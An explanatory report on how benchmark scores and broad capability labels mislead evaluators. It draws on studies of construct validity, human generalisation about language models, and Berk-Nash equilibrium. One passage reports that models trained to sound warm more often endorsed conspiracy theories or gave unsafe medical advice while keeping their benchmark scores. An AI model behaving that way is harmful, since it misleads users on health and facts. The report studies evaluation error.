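# How broad capability labels and benchmark summaries mislead evaluators, and how to find and correct the errors

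## From a test result to a belief about what a system can do

AI evaluation means finding out what an artificial intelligence system can do, usually by giving it tasks and recording how it performs. Developers evaluate their models before release, regulators use the results to judge risk, and companies use them to decide which work to hand over. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write code or, with added software, carry out tasks on a computer. Most people who draw conclusions from an evaluation don't see everything that happened in it. They get a label such as "good at mathematics", a percentage and perhaps a few sample answers, and they fill in the rest with assumptions. In this report, an evaluator is anyone who draws such conclusions, from the engineer who ran the test to the official who read one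 line about it in a briefing.

Evaluators usually test a system with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring the answers. A summary score combines the results on many items or many benchmarks into one number. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and broke each into a phenomenon (the abstract thing someone wants to measure), a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the answers, and a claim based on the scores. One of their examples is GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning", the task is to write a short answer to each problem, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches the stored one.

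Several steps lie between those school problems and a statement about reasoning. The system answers the test items, and a grader grades the answers. A formula, nearly always an average, combines the grades into a summary score. Somebody then assigns the score to a capability category, a label such as "reasoning" or "coding" that groups different tasks, and the evaluator forms a belief about tasks that nobody tested.

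Suppose a benchmark labelled "mathematics" has 1,000 items, of which 800 are algebra items and 200 are word problems. A system answers 760 of the algebra items correctly (95%) and 90 of the word problems (45%), or 850 in total. The evaluator hears only "85% in mathematics", as is common in practice. The evaluator can become more confident in a belief formed this way as more scores come in, and breaking the 85% down by item type would reveal the weakness on word problems. But the error starts earlier, when the evaluator infers what the system can do from what it did.

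### Performance and capability

Performance is a system's observed answers to particular items on a particular occasion. A capability is what a system would reliably succeed at under stated conditions. Nobody observes a capability directly, so evaluators have to infer it from performance.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue that a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed at doing it if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that a model is an agent with intentions. They identify the model with its core mathematical function and treat everything around it as background conditions, including the software that splits text into units, the settings that control randomness, and any instructions that a developer inserts before the user's first message. Two evaluators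 can therefore test the same model under different conditions and disagree about what it can do, even if both calculated their results correctly.

A system's score can rise without any change in its capability, as a maze example in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) shows. An evaluator can report either the percentage of test mazes that a system solved or the largest maze that it solves reliably. Adding a hundred tiny mazes to the test raises the percentage but doesn't change the largest maze. Burden grants that a system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50% on the same test, but neither may be any good if the items were trivially easy.

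Cognitive scientists have long distinguished similarly between competence and performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) illustrates the distinction with two students. One passes a test by cheating, without knowing the material, and the other knows the material well but fails because of anxiety. A test result alone, whether a pass or a fail, is therefore weaker evidence about competence than it looks.

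Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that people present benchmark scores as measurements when they are really inferences, and that each inference presupposes some theory of what being capable means. The theory behind nearly all current benchmarks comes from classical test theory, a branch of psychometrics, and fits in one line:

φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the score that someone observed, θ is the true score and ε is random error. The error must average zero and have nothing to do with the true score. If that holds, repeated testing with equivalent forms of a test brings the average closer and closer to θ. For people the assumption is tolerable. Jo and Wilson think that language models break it systematically, because their mistakes depend on things that have little to do with the ability in question. They rewrite the equation for a single item *i* as

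φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where s is the effect of how the item happens to be worded, r the effect of settings such as the degree of randomness in the output, and g the effect of context such as hidden instructions. These terms are not noise. If a setting drags down every answer in a run, adding another thousand items will not average the effect away.

How well a score supports a claim about a capability depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability its makers claim it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for things like personality that no one can check directly. Harding and Sharadin explain it with a man who says he can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If the examiner tests him only on Yuan dynasty vases, his success is evidence for his claim only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike. *Establishing Construct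 Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes how machine-learning researchers carried over the everyday habit of attributing capabilities to people, and designed tests closely modeled on tests for humans. Human testing has established standards for checking that a test measures what it should, but language-model researchers often don't ask whether theirs do. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they commonly report a benchmark result as if it were the general capability.

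### What each step leaves out

The items in a benchmark are a sample from a much larger set of possible items, often chosen for convenience. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used only readily available data. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Benchmarks also usually give each question in only one wording, so evaluators cannot tell whether another wording would have changed the result.

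A test produces a transcript, the full record of what the system wrote and did on each item, but most of it is left out of the later steps. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that looking only at final outputs makes systems easy to compare but risks losing rich information about how they behaved along the way. For example, when only the final answer is kept, a correct answer reached by sound derivation looks the same as a lucky guess.

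Grading removes more information about what a system can do. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact match for at least part of their grading, and 21.1% required a particular output format that can be hard for a model to produce, so an answer may be marked wrong because of a misplaced bracket. The official answer may also be open to dispute. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that human participants agreed with the official answers to items from nine benchmarks only 69.7% of the time on average. Several of those benchmarks covered matters such as irony and dark humour, where disagreement is expected, so the figure tells us little about a test of algebra. But it shows that an answer key can contain judgements that many people would not share.

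Averaging the results then hides which items the system failed and how consistently it passed the others. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the second problem with a constructed example in which two models attempt each of ten tasks four times. One model solves the same six tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest. The other solves nine of the tasks on some attempts, but none on all four attempts. Both could have a pass rate of 60%, so the pass rate would not help an employer choose between them for six jobs that had to be done without supervision.

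The category label, by contrast, adds meaning that the number never had. About four in five of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Most treated the phenomenon as a composite of several abilities. Jo and Wilson point out that even a single question in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of understanding and reasoning, may require factual recall, command of language and more than one form of reasoning. Splitting the score by subject does not solve this problem. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that such a breakdown still shows only aggregate performance, and that a score measures a capability only when the evaluation accounts for the items' demands or difficulty.

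The last step is to draw a conclusion that goes beyond the test. Burden argues that evaluation is fundamentally prediction, because anyone who declares a system fit for purpose is predicting how it will do on future tasks. He asks the reader to imagine that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could defeat a world champion but lose to an amateur. Calling it "good at chess" would then mislead people, because they normally infer from the phrase that a system that beats a strong player will also beat a weak one.

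The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls the capabilities of general-purpose AI "jagged". On evidence published before December 2025, leading systems answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science but had trouble counting the objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. Examples like these can go out of date quickly. Performance also varies within what looks like a single subject. In one study the report cites, AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. The report concludes that this variability makes capabilities hard to assess with a single metric.

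They also describe an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests before release and in actual use. In one experiment, training language models to sound warm or empathetic made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. The test items may partly explain the gap, since fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined used complete real-world tasks.

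### Three sources of error

Information lost between a test result and what people conclude from it leads to wrong beliefs in three ways, and each needs a different correction.

The evaluator may be working from an incomplete description of performance. For example, an evaluator who hears "85% in mathematics" isn't told which items the system failed, how many attempts it had, or what it wrote on the way to each answer, even though somebody knew these facts or could have known them.

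A summary may also mix unlike things. In the invented test, "mathematics" covers two kinds of item on which the system behaves quite differently, and the 85% figure describes neither. Even an evaluator who has every record can make this mistake if they keep thinking of mathematics as one ability with one level.

Unexamined background assumptions are harder to notice. They must be true for the result to support the conclusion, but the test did not check them. One such assumption is that there was no contamination, meaning that the model's training data did not include test items or their answers. Bengio and colleagues report that most developers do not track or disclose contamination. Evaluators can also adopt assumptions without noticing when they use methods from human testing. Millière and Rathkopf point out that inferences in experimental psychology rely on many beliefs about how people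 typically operate, and that there is no prior reason to expect those beliefs to hold for language models. For example, an examiner who sees a student solve hard equations will usually assume that the student can also set up an equation from a paragraph of text. That assumption is badly wrong for the invented system.

Publishing all 1,000 graded answers would complete the description and let readers separate the algebra from the word problems, but it would not show whether the algebra items had been in the training data.

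### Too much credit and too little

Discussion of benchmarks tends to focus on inflated scores, with good reason. Contamination lets a model repeat an answer it could not have worked out, and Bengio and colleagues note that multiple-choice formats leave room for shortcuts. But the chain from a test result to a belief about a system can also hide an ability the system has. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite errors. Anthropomorphism is reading human-like qualities into a system's output too easily. Anthropocentric bias, a term from Millière and Rathkopf, includes dismissing a capacity because the system does not exercise it in a recognisably human way, or holding the system to a standard that people would not meet either.

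Millière and Rathkopf describe a seemingly sound comparison that underestimated language models. Researchers had found that people beat the models at matching verbs to their subjects across deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Such preparation is part of elicitation, which means the prompting, tools, time and training an evaluator uses to get a system's best performance on a test. Time matters because the same model can fail a problem when it has to answer at once and solve it when it can write out more intermediate steps. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers overlook these factors partly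 out of a reasonable wish to resist hype. They observe that people who study language models almost always use the competence–performance distinction to question successes, and seldom to question failures.

A low score is weak evidence that a system cannot do a task. Bengio and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on the chosen examples and prompts, which makes it difficult to show inability with high confidence. They are especially concerned about dangerous tasks, where wrongly concluding that a system is incapable could lead to serious harm.

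A single score can lead the same person to trust a system too much on some tasks and too little on others. The evaluator who believes "85% in mathematics" will trust the invented system with word problems that it mostly gets wrong, and will double-check its algebra more often than its record warrants. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) mathematically models a worker deciding whether to hand a task to an AI system whose true chance of success is 0.65. A worker who believes the chance is 0.7 may rely on the system too much, while one who believes it is 0.6 does more of the work by hand, which avoids some harmful delegation but also misses gains the system could have delivered. These are results from a model, not observations of people at work, but they come from beliefs that are wrong by only five percentage points, while the evaluator of the invented system is wrong by 40 points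 on word problems.

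## How people generalise from the results they see

Most people who decide what to use a language model for have seen only its answers to the few questions they happened to ask, rather than a score such as "85% in mathematics" that covers many items. They guess from those answers how it would do on other questions, and they give it the work they expect it to do well. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function.

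The function b(x | x′, f) describes how a person generalises from one question to another. Here f is the model, x′ is a question whose answer the person has seen, and x is a question the person has not asked. The value of b, from 0 to 1, is the person's belief that the model would answer x correctly. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to manage elementary mathematics too, but draw no conclusion about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

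### How a better model can do worse

A benchmark gives every model the same questions. If p(x) is the weight of each question in the test, and t is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x))

Outside the test people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they believe about the model. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x | f), the weight that each question has in what people actually give to model f:

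Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

A new model can change this second sum by getting different questions right or by leading people to ask it different questions.

One model dominates another if it correctly answers every question that the other answers correctly. On a fixed test, the dominant model always scores at least as high, but Vafa and colleagues use an imagined example to show that this can fail when people choose the questions. Two models both answer all arithmetic questions correctly, and the narrow model can do nothing else. The broad model can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user correctly concludes that the narrow model is good only for arithmetic and uses it for nothing else. The same user wrongly concludes that the broad model can do all mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question, including the single-variable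 calculus it can't do.

Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The narrow model gives 100 right answers and none wrong. The broad model gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so its error rate in use is 33% instead of zero. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful. If it does more harm, the user would have been better off with the narrow model. The same inference would usually have been right about a student.

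Vafa and colleagues also prove a general version, which applies to any two models where one dominates the other, the better model fails at least one question, and the weaker model answers at least one correctly. If people give the better model only a question it fails, and the weaker model only a question it can answer, the better model scores zero and the weaker model scores 100%. Nobody would choose questions that way on purpose, so the proof shows only that a reversal is possible. How often it happens depends on how people generalise.

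### What the survey found

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey with questions from 79 tasks. Of these, 57 came from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional subjects, and 22 from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks meant to be difficult for language models. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name any model.

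In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people did not change their estimates. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would lead people to change their estimates, and used more of those pairs in each new round. They collected 18,972 judgements. Because of this selection, the judgements are good evidence of how people generalise when they think two questions are related, but not of how often they think so.

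People changed their minds in predictable ways. On 492 held-out pairs, BERT predicted from the text whether people would revise their estimates with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.81. This is the chance that it scored a random pair that changed people's minds higher than a random pair that did not. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect predictor would get 1. A baseline that used only whether the model had answered the first question correctly reached 0.60.

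Failures affected people more than successes. BERT predicted a 46% chance that a wrong answer would change someone's estimate for another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would probably not change people's expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. One respondent explained why they changed their estimate by saying, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

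Vafa and colleagues then asked how well these beliefs fitted eight models of the time, from small open models to GPT-4. They scored each belief b against the model's actual result y, which is 1 if the model got the question right and 0 if it got it wrong:

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The score is higher when people are confident in answers that turn out right and doubtful about answers that turn out wrong, and α sets how much the wrong answers matter. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their confidence reaches α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% threshold, with 0.569, and also at 90%. At 99% it scored lowest, with 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest, with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence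 when mistakes matter a lot.

The evidence for that last step is weak. At the strict threshold (α = 99), the best and worst models' scores differ by only 0.013, and each score is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The formula counts almost only wrong answers at this threshold, so the scores mean that people were a little over 60% confident in each of the eight models on questions it then got wrong, with a difference of only a percentage point or two between models.

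The beliefs in this simulation came from BERT's predictions, not from people who had watched the eight models. The only thing about a model that affected them was whether it had answered the first question correctly. In the simulation, a model that answers more questions correctly therefore gets more confidence on all questions, including the ones it fails. Real users might learn where a particular model is weak. Vafa and colleagues studied generalisation from one answer at a time, and they expect the way people generalise to change as they get used to language models. Developers have since replaced all eight models, so the ranking is out of date, but the argument about dominance does not depend on it.

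In a small side experiment with chemistry questions and logic puzzles, the researchers also compared beliefs about language models with beliefs about people. Respondents who were confident that a person would answer correctly were right more often than those who were equally confident about a model. This fits the idea that people judge models by rules that work for other people, though the experiment covered only two kinds of task.

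### Expecting a model to choose as people do

A laboratory experiment found a similar habit in a setting with no right answers. In January 2025 He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 people in the United States to make nine economic choices, such as how much to bet or how much to give to a stranger. The subjects then predicted what an AI chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had chosen on average when told to act for a human user. They saw the chatbot's exact instructions and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the actual average.

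| Choice | People's average | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

He and colleagues measured where the average prediction P lay between the average human choice X and the average AI choice Y:

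accuracy = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

A value of 1 means the prediction matched the AI's choice, 0 means it matched the human choice, and 0.5 means it was halfway between the two. In the betting problem, the prediction was about 25 tokens from GPT-4o's choice and 4 from the human one, which gives a value of 0.15. Values across the nine problems ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

People also expected the AI to resemble them personally. In the betting problem, subjects who bet 10 tokens more than average gave predictions of GPT-4o's bet that were nearly 4 tokens higher. Generous subjects also expected the AI to be generous in a new problem where they had made no choice themselves, so they were not simply repeating their own answers.

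Frequent users of AI tools predicted no better than the others. The subjects got no feedback during the experiment, so we can't tell whether scoring their predictions would have helped. When He and colleagues asked another 300 people in September 2025 to predict other people's choices, the average predictions were much closer to the truth.

GPT-4o is an old model by now, and it had to choose without working through the problem. He and colleagues also compared the predictions with the choices of three other models of the period. Most predictions were still closer to people's choices than to the AI's, and the few exceptions were more common with the smaller models. The researchers accept that newer models may come nearer to what people expect, but they think the tendency to expect an AI to share one's own preferences will last longer, since people with different preferences make different predictions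 about the same AI.

They also show in theory how a better AI can leave its users worse off, much as in the calculus example. Suppose a user has no time to study a decision and can either take a default option, with an average loss of 1, or let an AI decide. If the AI decides, the loss is the square of its bias (how far off its choice is), but the user notices only half of that bias. When the bias is 2.1, the user expects a loss of 1.05², or about 1.10, and keeps the default. If a developer reduces the bias to 1.9, the user expects a loss of 0.95², or about 0.90, and lets the AI decide. The real loss is 1.9², or 3.61, which is more than three times the average loss from the default the user chose before the AI improved.

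### Whether errors follow human difficulty

The economists Dreyfuss and Raux found in 2024 that people assume the questions that are hard for humans are also hard for language models. This assumption can mislead them, because models don't fail mainly on the questions that people find hard.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, checked this for 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, using addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. They scored each item from 0 to 100 by how often people expected the average person to fail it. For example, unscrambling "efe" scored 18 and a sixteen-letter anagram scored 97.

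The models made more errors on items that people expected to be harder, so expected difficulty was a useful guide on average. But almost no level of difficulty was low enough for a user to count on a correct answer. Science was an exception, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on items of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. A user who had seen GPT-4 solve a hard anagram could therefore be wrong to trust it with an easy one.

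Newer models in the study also declined fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers instead, which removed a warning sign. The people Zhou and colleagues asked to check the models' answers often accepted wrong ones. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to verify, were the only tasks on which the checkers missed few enough errors for the models to be safe to use.

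### Tests on newer models

Zhou and colleagues left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, which are now common. Tests from 2025 and 2026 include such models, and the results vary considerably by task.

Some studies support people's expectation that models will struggle with the tasks people find hard. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the outcomes of scientific experiments. The models were more accurate on experiments that people had rated as easier and more feasible to predict, but the models' own confidence ratings did not separate right answers from wrong ones. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) gave people and small models code that had been deliberately made hard to read. Models trained for reasoning tended to struggle with the same tasks as people, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47, where 1 would mean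 the same ranking of tasks. Models trained for coding or for following instructions showed almost no such link.

Like people, a model can also be hard to predict, because success on one question does not always mean success on a very similar one. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), both people and models did well on a short problem about soup in which the right answer was "warmer". Both did badly when a one-word change put the soup on a table and made the right answer "colder".

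Mathematics has an unusually good record of what people find hard. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses 339 problems from South Korea's national college entrance exam, with official error rates from hundreds of thousands of students. Those error rates accounted for 27% of the variation in models' average accuracy from problem to problem when the models had to answer at once, and 18% when they could reason at length. Part of the drop may be because extended reasoning left few errors to explain. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, got only two problems wrong.

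A summary score doesn't show which problems a model fails. Park and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models that each solve seven problems out of ten. One fails problems that people also find hard, and the other fails problems that people find easy. Someone who sees the first model solve a hard problem can reasonably trust it with easier ones, but the same inference about the second model would be a mistake. Park and colleagues also found real pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy whose errors differed in this way.

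*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that the difference between what is difficult for people and what is difficult for models grows as models get better at reasoning. Models write longer chains of reasoning for problems that people find hard, even when the model is likely to solve them. A user who takes a long chain of reasoning as a sign of likely error may therefore doubt a correct answer.

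The calculus example also has real counterparts. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested the reasoning models of the time on famous logic and mathematics puzzles, and on versions changed to make the solution trivial. The models did very well on the originals but tended to fail the trivial versions, in ways that suggested they had memorised the originals.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) found a larger gap on 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. There were only five problems of each kind, so the scores for single tasks are rough, but that could hardly explain the overall gap. The models also tended to succeed on different problems, so a user who saw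 one count the regions correctly would have learned little about whether another could.

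## Why more evidence can leave a wrong belief in place

Someone who has seen only one or two of a system's answers can easily misjudge the next one. Seeing more answers corrects this as long as the truth is among the possibilities the person is willing to consider. If it isn't, no amount of data can lead them to it. A set of hypotheses that excludes the truth is called a misspecified model, where "model" means a person's assumptions, not an AI system.

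### One success rate for all of mathematics

The evaluator of the invented test knows that the system answered 850 of 1,000 mathematics items correctly, but not that it solved 95% of the algebra items and 45% of the word problems. They assume the system has the same success rate, θ, on every mathematics item. Before the test, they consider every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

Bayes' rule tells them how to revise this belief. Each value of θ becomes more or less probable depending on how well it predicted the answers. The probability of any particular sequence of 850 right answers and 150 wrong ones is

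θ⁸⁵⁰ · (1 − θ)¹⁵⁰

Rescaling this so that the total probability is 1 gives the curve Beta(851, 151), where 851 is the number of right answers plus one and 151 is the number of wrong answers plus one. Its mean is 84.9%, and 95% of the probability lies between about 83% and 87%. The evaluator is now almost certain that the system solves more than 80% of word problems.

Further testing with the same mix of items makes evaluators more confident in the wrong belief. After 100,000 items with 85,000 right answers, the interval runs from 84.8% to 85.2%, but the true accuracy on word problems is still 45%.

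The belief settles on 85% because that is the single rate that fits both kinds of item least badly. Statisticians measure the fit with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each possible outcome, they take the logarithm of its true probability divided by the probability under the hypothesis, and then average these logarithms using the true probabilities. The divergence is zero if the hypothesis is exactly right and positive otherwise. For the invented system it is

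K(θ) = 0.8 · [0.95 ln(0.95/θ) + 0.05 ln(0.05/(1 − θ))] + 0.2 · [0.45 ln(0.45/θ) + 0.55 ln(0.55/(1 − θ))]

The first bracket covers the algebra items, which make up 80% of the test, and the second covers the word problems. Only the terms with θ in them matter for finding the minimum. Since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85, those terms add up to

−0.85 ln θ − 0.15 ln(1 − θ)

The slope of this expression is zero when 0.85/θ = 0.15/(1 − θ), which gives θ = 0.85. The divergence there is 0.126, compared with 0.197 at the true algebra rate of 95% and 0.472 at the true word-problem rate of 45%. It never reaches zero because no single rate is right for both kinds of item.

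Small differences in divergence add up quickly. After *n* items, Bayes' rule favours one rate over another by a factor of roughly e raised to the power of *n* times the difference between their divergences. Between 85% and 95% the difference is 0.07, so the evaluator considers 85% about 1,100 times as likely as 95% after 100 items, and more than a million times as likely after 200. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, build on statistical work going back to 1966 that uses the same divergence to characterise such beliefs. They add that a person who follows Bayes' rule can always expect their own beliefs to converge, but if their model leaves out the truth, this expectation guarantees nothing about where the beliefs will go.

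An evaluator who records only right and wrong answers will not notice the poor fit, because a rate of 85% accurately predicts the overall share of right answers as long as the mix of algebra items and word problems stays the same. If the next test had equal numbers of each, the score would drop to 70%, and the evaluator might conclude that the system had got worse.

Even a run of word problems would not help much. Suppose the system gets ten of them and solves five. With a true rate of 85%, a result that bad would happen only about once in a hundred tries. But the evaluator assumes a single success rate for all problems, so they can explain the result only by bad luck or a slightly lower rate. The ten new answers move their mean estimate from 84.9% to 84.6%. No result can force them to reconsider the assumption, because every mix of right and wrong answers is possible at every rate between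 0 and 1. The original 1,000 answers would have been enough to reveal the weakness if the evaluator had allowed a separate rate for word problems.

### When choices decide what the evaluator sees

So far the items came from a fixed test, but people who choose which work to give an AI see results only for that work. Suppose the evaluator has a colleague who solves 70% of each kind of problem, and the evaluator gives each kind to either the colleague or the AI, depending on which they think is better at it. The evaluator still believes that the AI has one success rate for all of mathematics.

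| Work given to the AI | Success rate the evaluator sees | What they do next |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 85% | Keep giving it everything |
| Only algebra | 95% | Give it the word problems too |
| Only word problems | 45% | Take everything back |
| Nothing | No results | Carry on, if they already thought it was worse than 70% |

Giving the AI only the algebra works best and would produce 900 right answers per 1,000 problems in the original mix. But the evaluator will not keep doing this, because they infer from the good algebra results that the AI must be good at word problems too. They can settle on giving it everything, which produces 850 right answers, or giving it nothing.

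Esponda and Pouzo's concept of Berk-Nash equilibrium describes situations like this, where a person's choices make sense given their beliefs, and their beliefs fit what they see as well as their assumptions allow. In the simplest case one person chooses an action x and observes a consequence y. Q(y | x) is the true probability of y after action x, and Q_θ(y | x) is its probability under hypothesis θ. The divergence now depends on the action:

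K(x, θ) = Σ Q(y | x) · ln[Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x)]

where the sum runs over all possible consequences. An action x* is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a hypothesis θ* such that

1. x* gives the highest expected payoff if θ* is true, and
2. θ* has the smallest K(x*, θ) of all the hypotheses that the person considers.

The full definition also covers several players, random choices and people who divide their belief among equally good hypotheses. Esponda and Pouzo's main result is that if people keep learning by Bayes' rule and their behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. But it may never settle down, as in the economist Yaw Nyarko's example of a seller who has a wrong idea of demand and for whom no single price is stable.

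If the person's hypotheses include the truth, and only one of them matches what they see, Berk-Nash equilibrium is the same as the ordinary Nash equilibrium of game theory. Economists had already studied people who are wrong because they never try the alternative, like the evaluator who gives the AI nothing. Errors from a misspecified model are harder to correct because the person can keep experimenting and still be wrong.

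In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises or criticises a student after each performance. The student's performances vary purely by chance, so an unusually good one tends to be followed by a worse one. The instructor doesn't allow for this. She believes each performance equals the last one plus the effect of her feedback and some noise. If she praises every above-average performance and criticises every below-average one, the next performance is on average 0.8 standard deviations lower after praise and 0.8 higher after criticism, so she concludes that praise does harm and criticism helps. She then begins to criticise some slightly above-average performances too, and the results still fit her belief that criticism works.

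Esponda and Pouzo say people might hold such models for several reasons, including mental shortcuts, the complexity of the world and a wish not to read too much into limited data. Attention also takes effort, as the economist Joshua Schwartzstein has argued. An evaluator who sees no reason to note which items are word problems will not have the records that would show why the distinction matters. The economist Philippe Jehiel developed a theory of players who group different situations into one class and expect the average behaviour of the class in each of them. Esponda and Pouzo show that his equilibrium is a special case of theirs. The invented evaluator makes the same kind of mistake by treating algebra and word problems as one class.

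### The ability model

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, used Berk-Nash equilibrium to study how people judge an AI. The people in their theory are more sophisticated than the evaluator with one success rate, because they know that some tasks are harder than others. They believe that an AI or a person has a single level of ability, θ, and that its chance of solving a task of difficulty δ is p(θ, δ). The chance rises with ability and falls with difficulty. A third condition says that if θ′ is a higher ability than θ, and δ′ a higher difficulty than δ, then

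p(θ′, δ′) / p(θ, δ′) ≥ p(θ′, δ) / p(θ, δ)

Dreyfuss and Raux assume that success on a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and that failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one. For example, a strong student might solve 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 90% and 20%. The strong student is three times as likely to solve a hard problem but only 1.1 times as likely to solve an easy one. The weak student is ten times as likely to fail an easy problem but only twice as likely to fail a hard one.

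This is a reasonable way to judge people, and the designers of school tests use similar models. The trouble begins when someone applies human difficulty to an AI, which Dreyfuss and Raux call human projection. They write the difficulty that a person perceives for an AI as

perceived difficulty = λ · human difficulty + (1 − λ) · AI difficulty

where λ runs from 0 for no projection to 1 for full projection. They derive this formula by assuming that a person starts from human difficulty and adjusts it using noisy information about what the AI finds hard. The less reliable that information is, the closer λ is to 1.

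### Predicting ChatGPT's answers

To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They measured human difficulty as the share of adults in an online sample who got a problem wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. Its success was unrelated to human difficulty, and it failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that nearly everyone solved.

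The researchers then asked 222 people to predict whether a randomly chosen person had solved certain problems, and asked 911 others to make the same predictions about ChatGPT. Neither group knew about the other. Participants first tried the problems themselves, and they earned a small bonus for accurate predictions.

Both groups relied on how hard the problems are for people. For every 10-point increase in difficulty, the predicted chance of success fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. On average, people expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65% of the hardest, which was too low. Their predictions explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results, while the predictions about people explained 39% of the variation in people's results. Part of that gap exists because the researchers compared predictions about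 people with the share who solved each problem, which is easier to predict than a single right or wrong answer.

The participants might have done better with a different chatbot. Dreyfuss and Raux also tested Google's Bard, which solved fewer problems overall, but its success rate fell by about 3 points for every 10 points of human difficulty, close to the slope people expected from ChatGPT. The Korean exam results in the previous section also show some link between human difficulty and the errors of newer models. Relying on human difficulty is therefore a mistake only to the extent that a system's results do not follow it, and the participants could not have known which kind of system they faced.

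Next, the researchers tested how people change their minds, with 231 participants judging a person and 809 judging ChatGPT. Each participant gave a prediction for one hard problem, learned whether the person or ChatGPT had solved a different problem, and then predicted again. When ChatGPT had solved the other problem, participants raised their estimate by about 1.6 points more for every 10 points harder that problem was. When it had failed, they lowered their estimate by about 0.8 points more for every 10 points easier the problem was.

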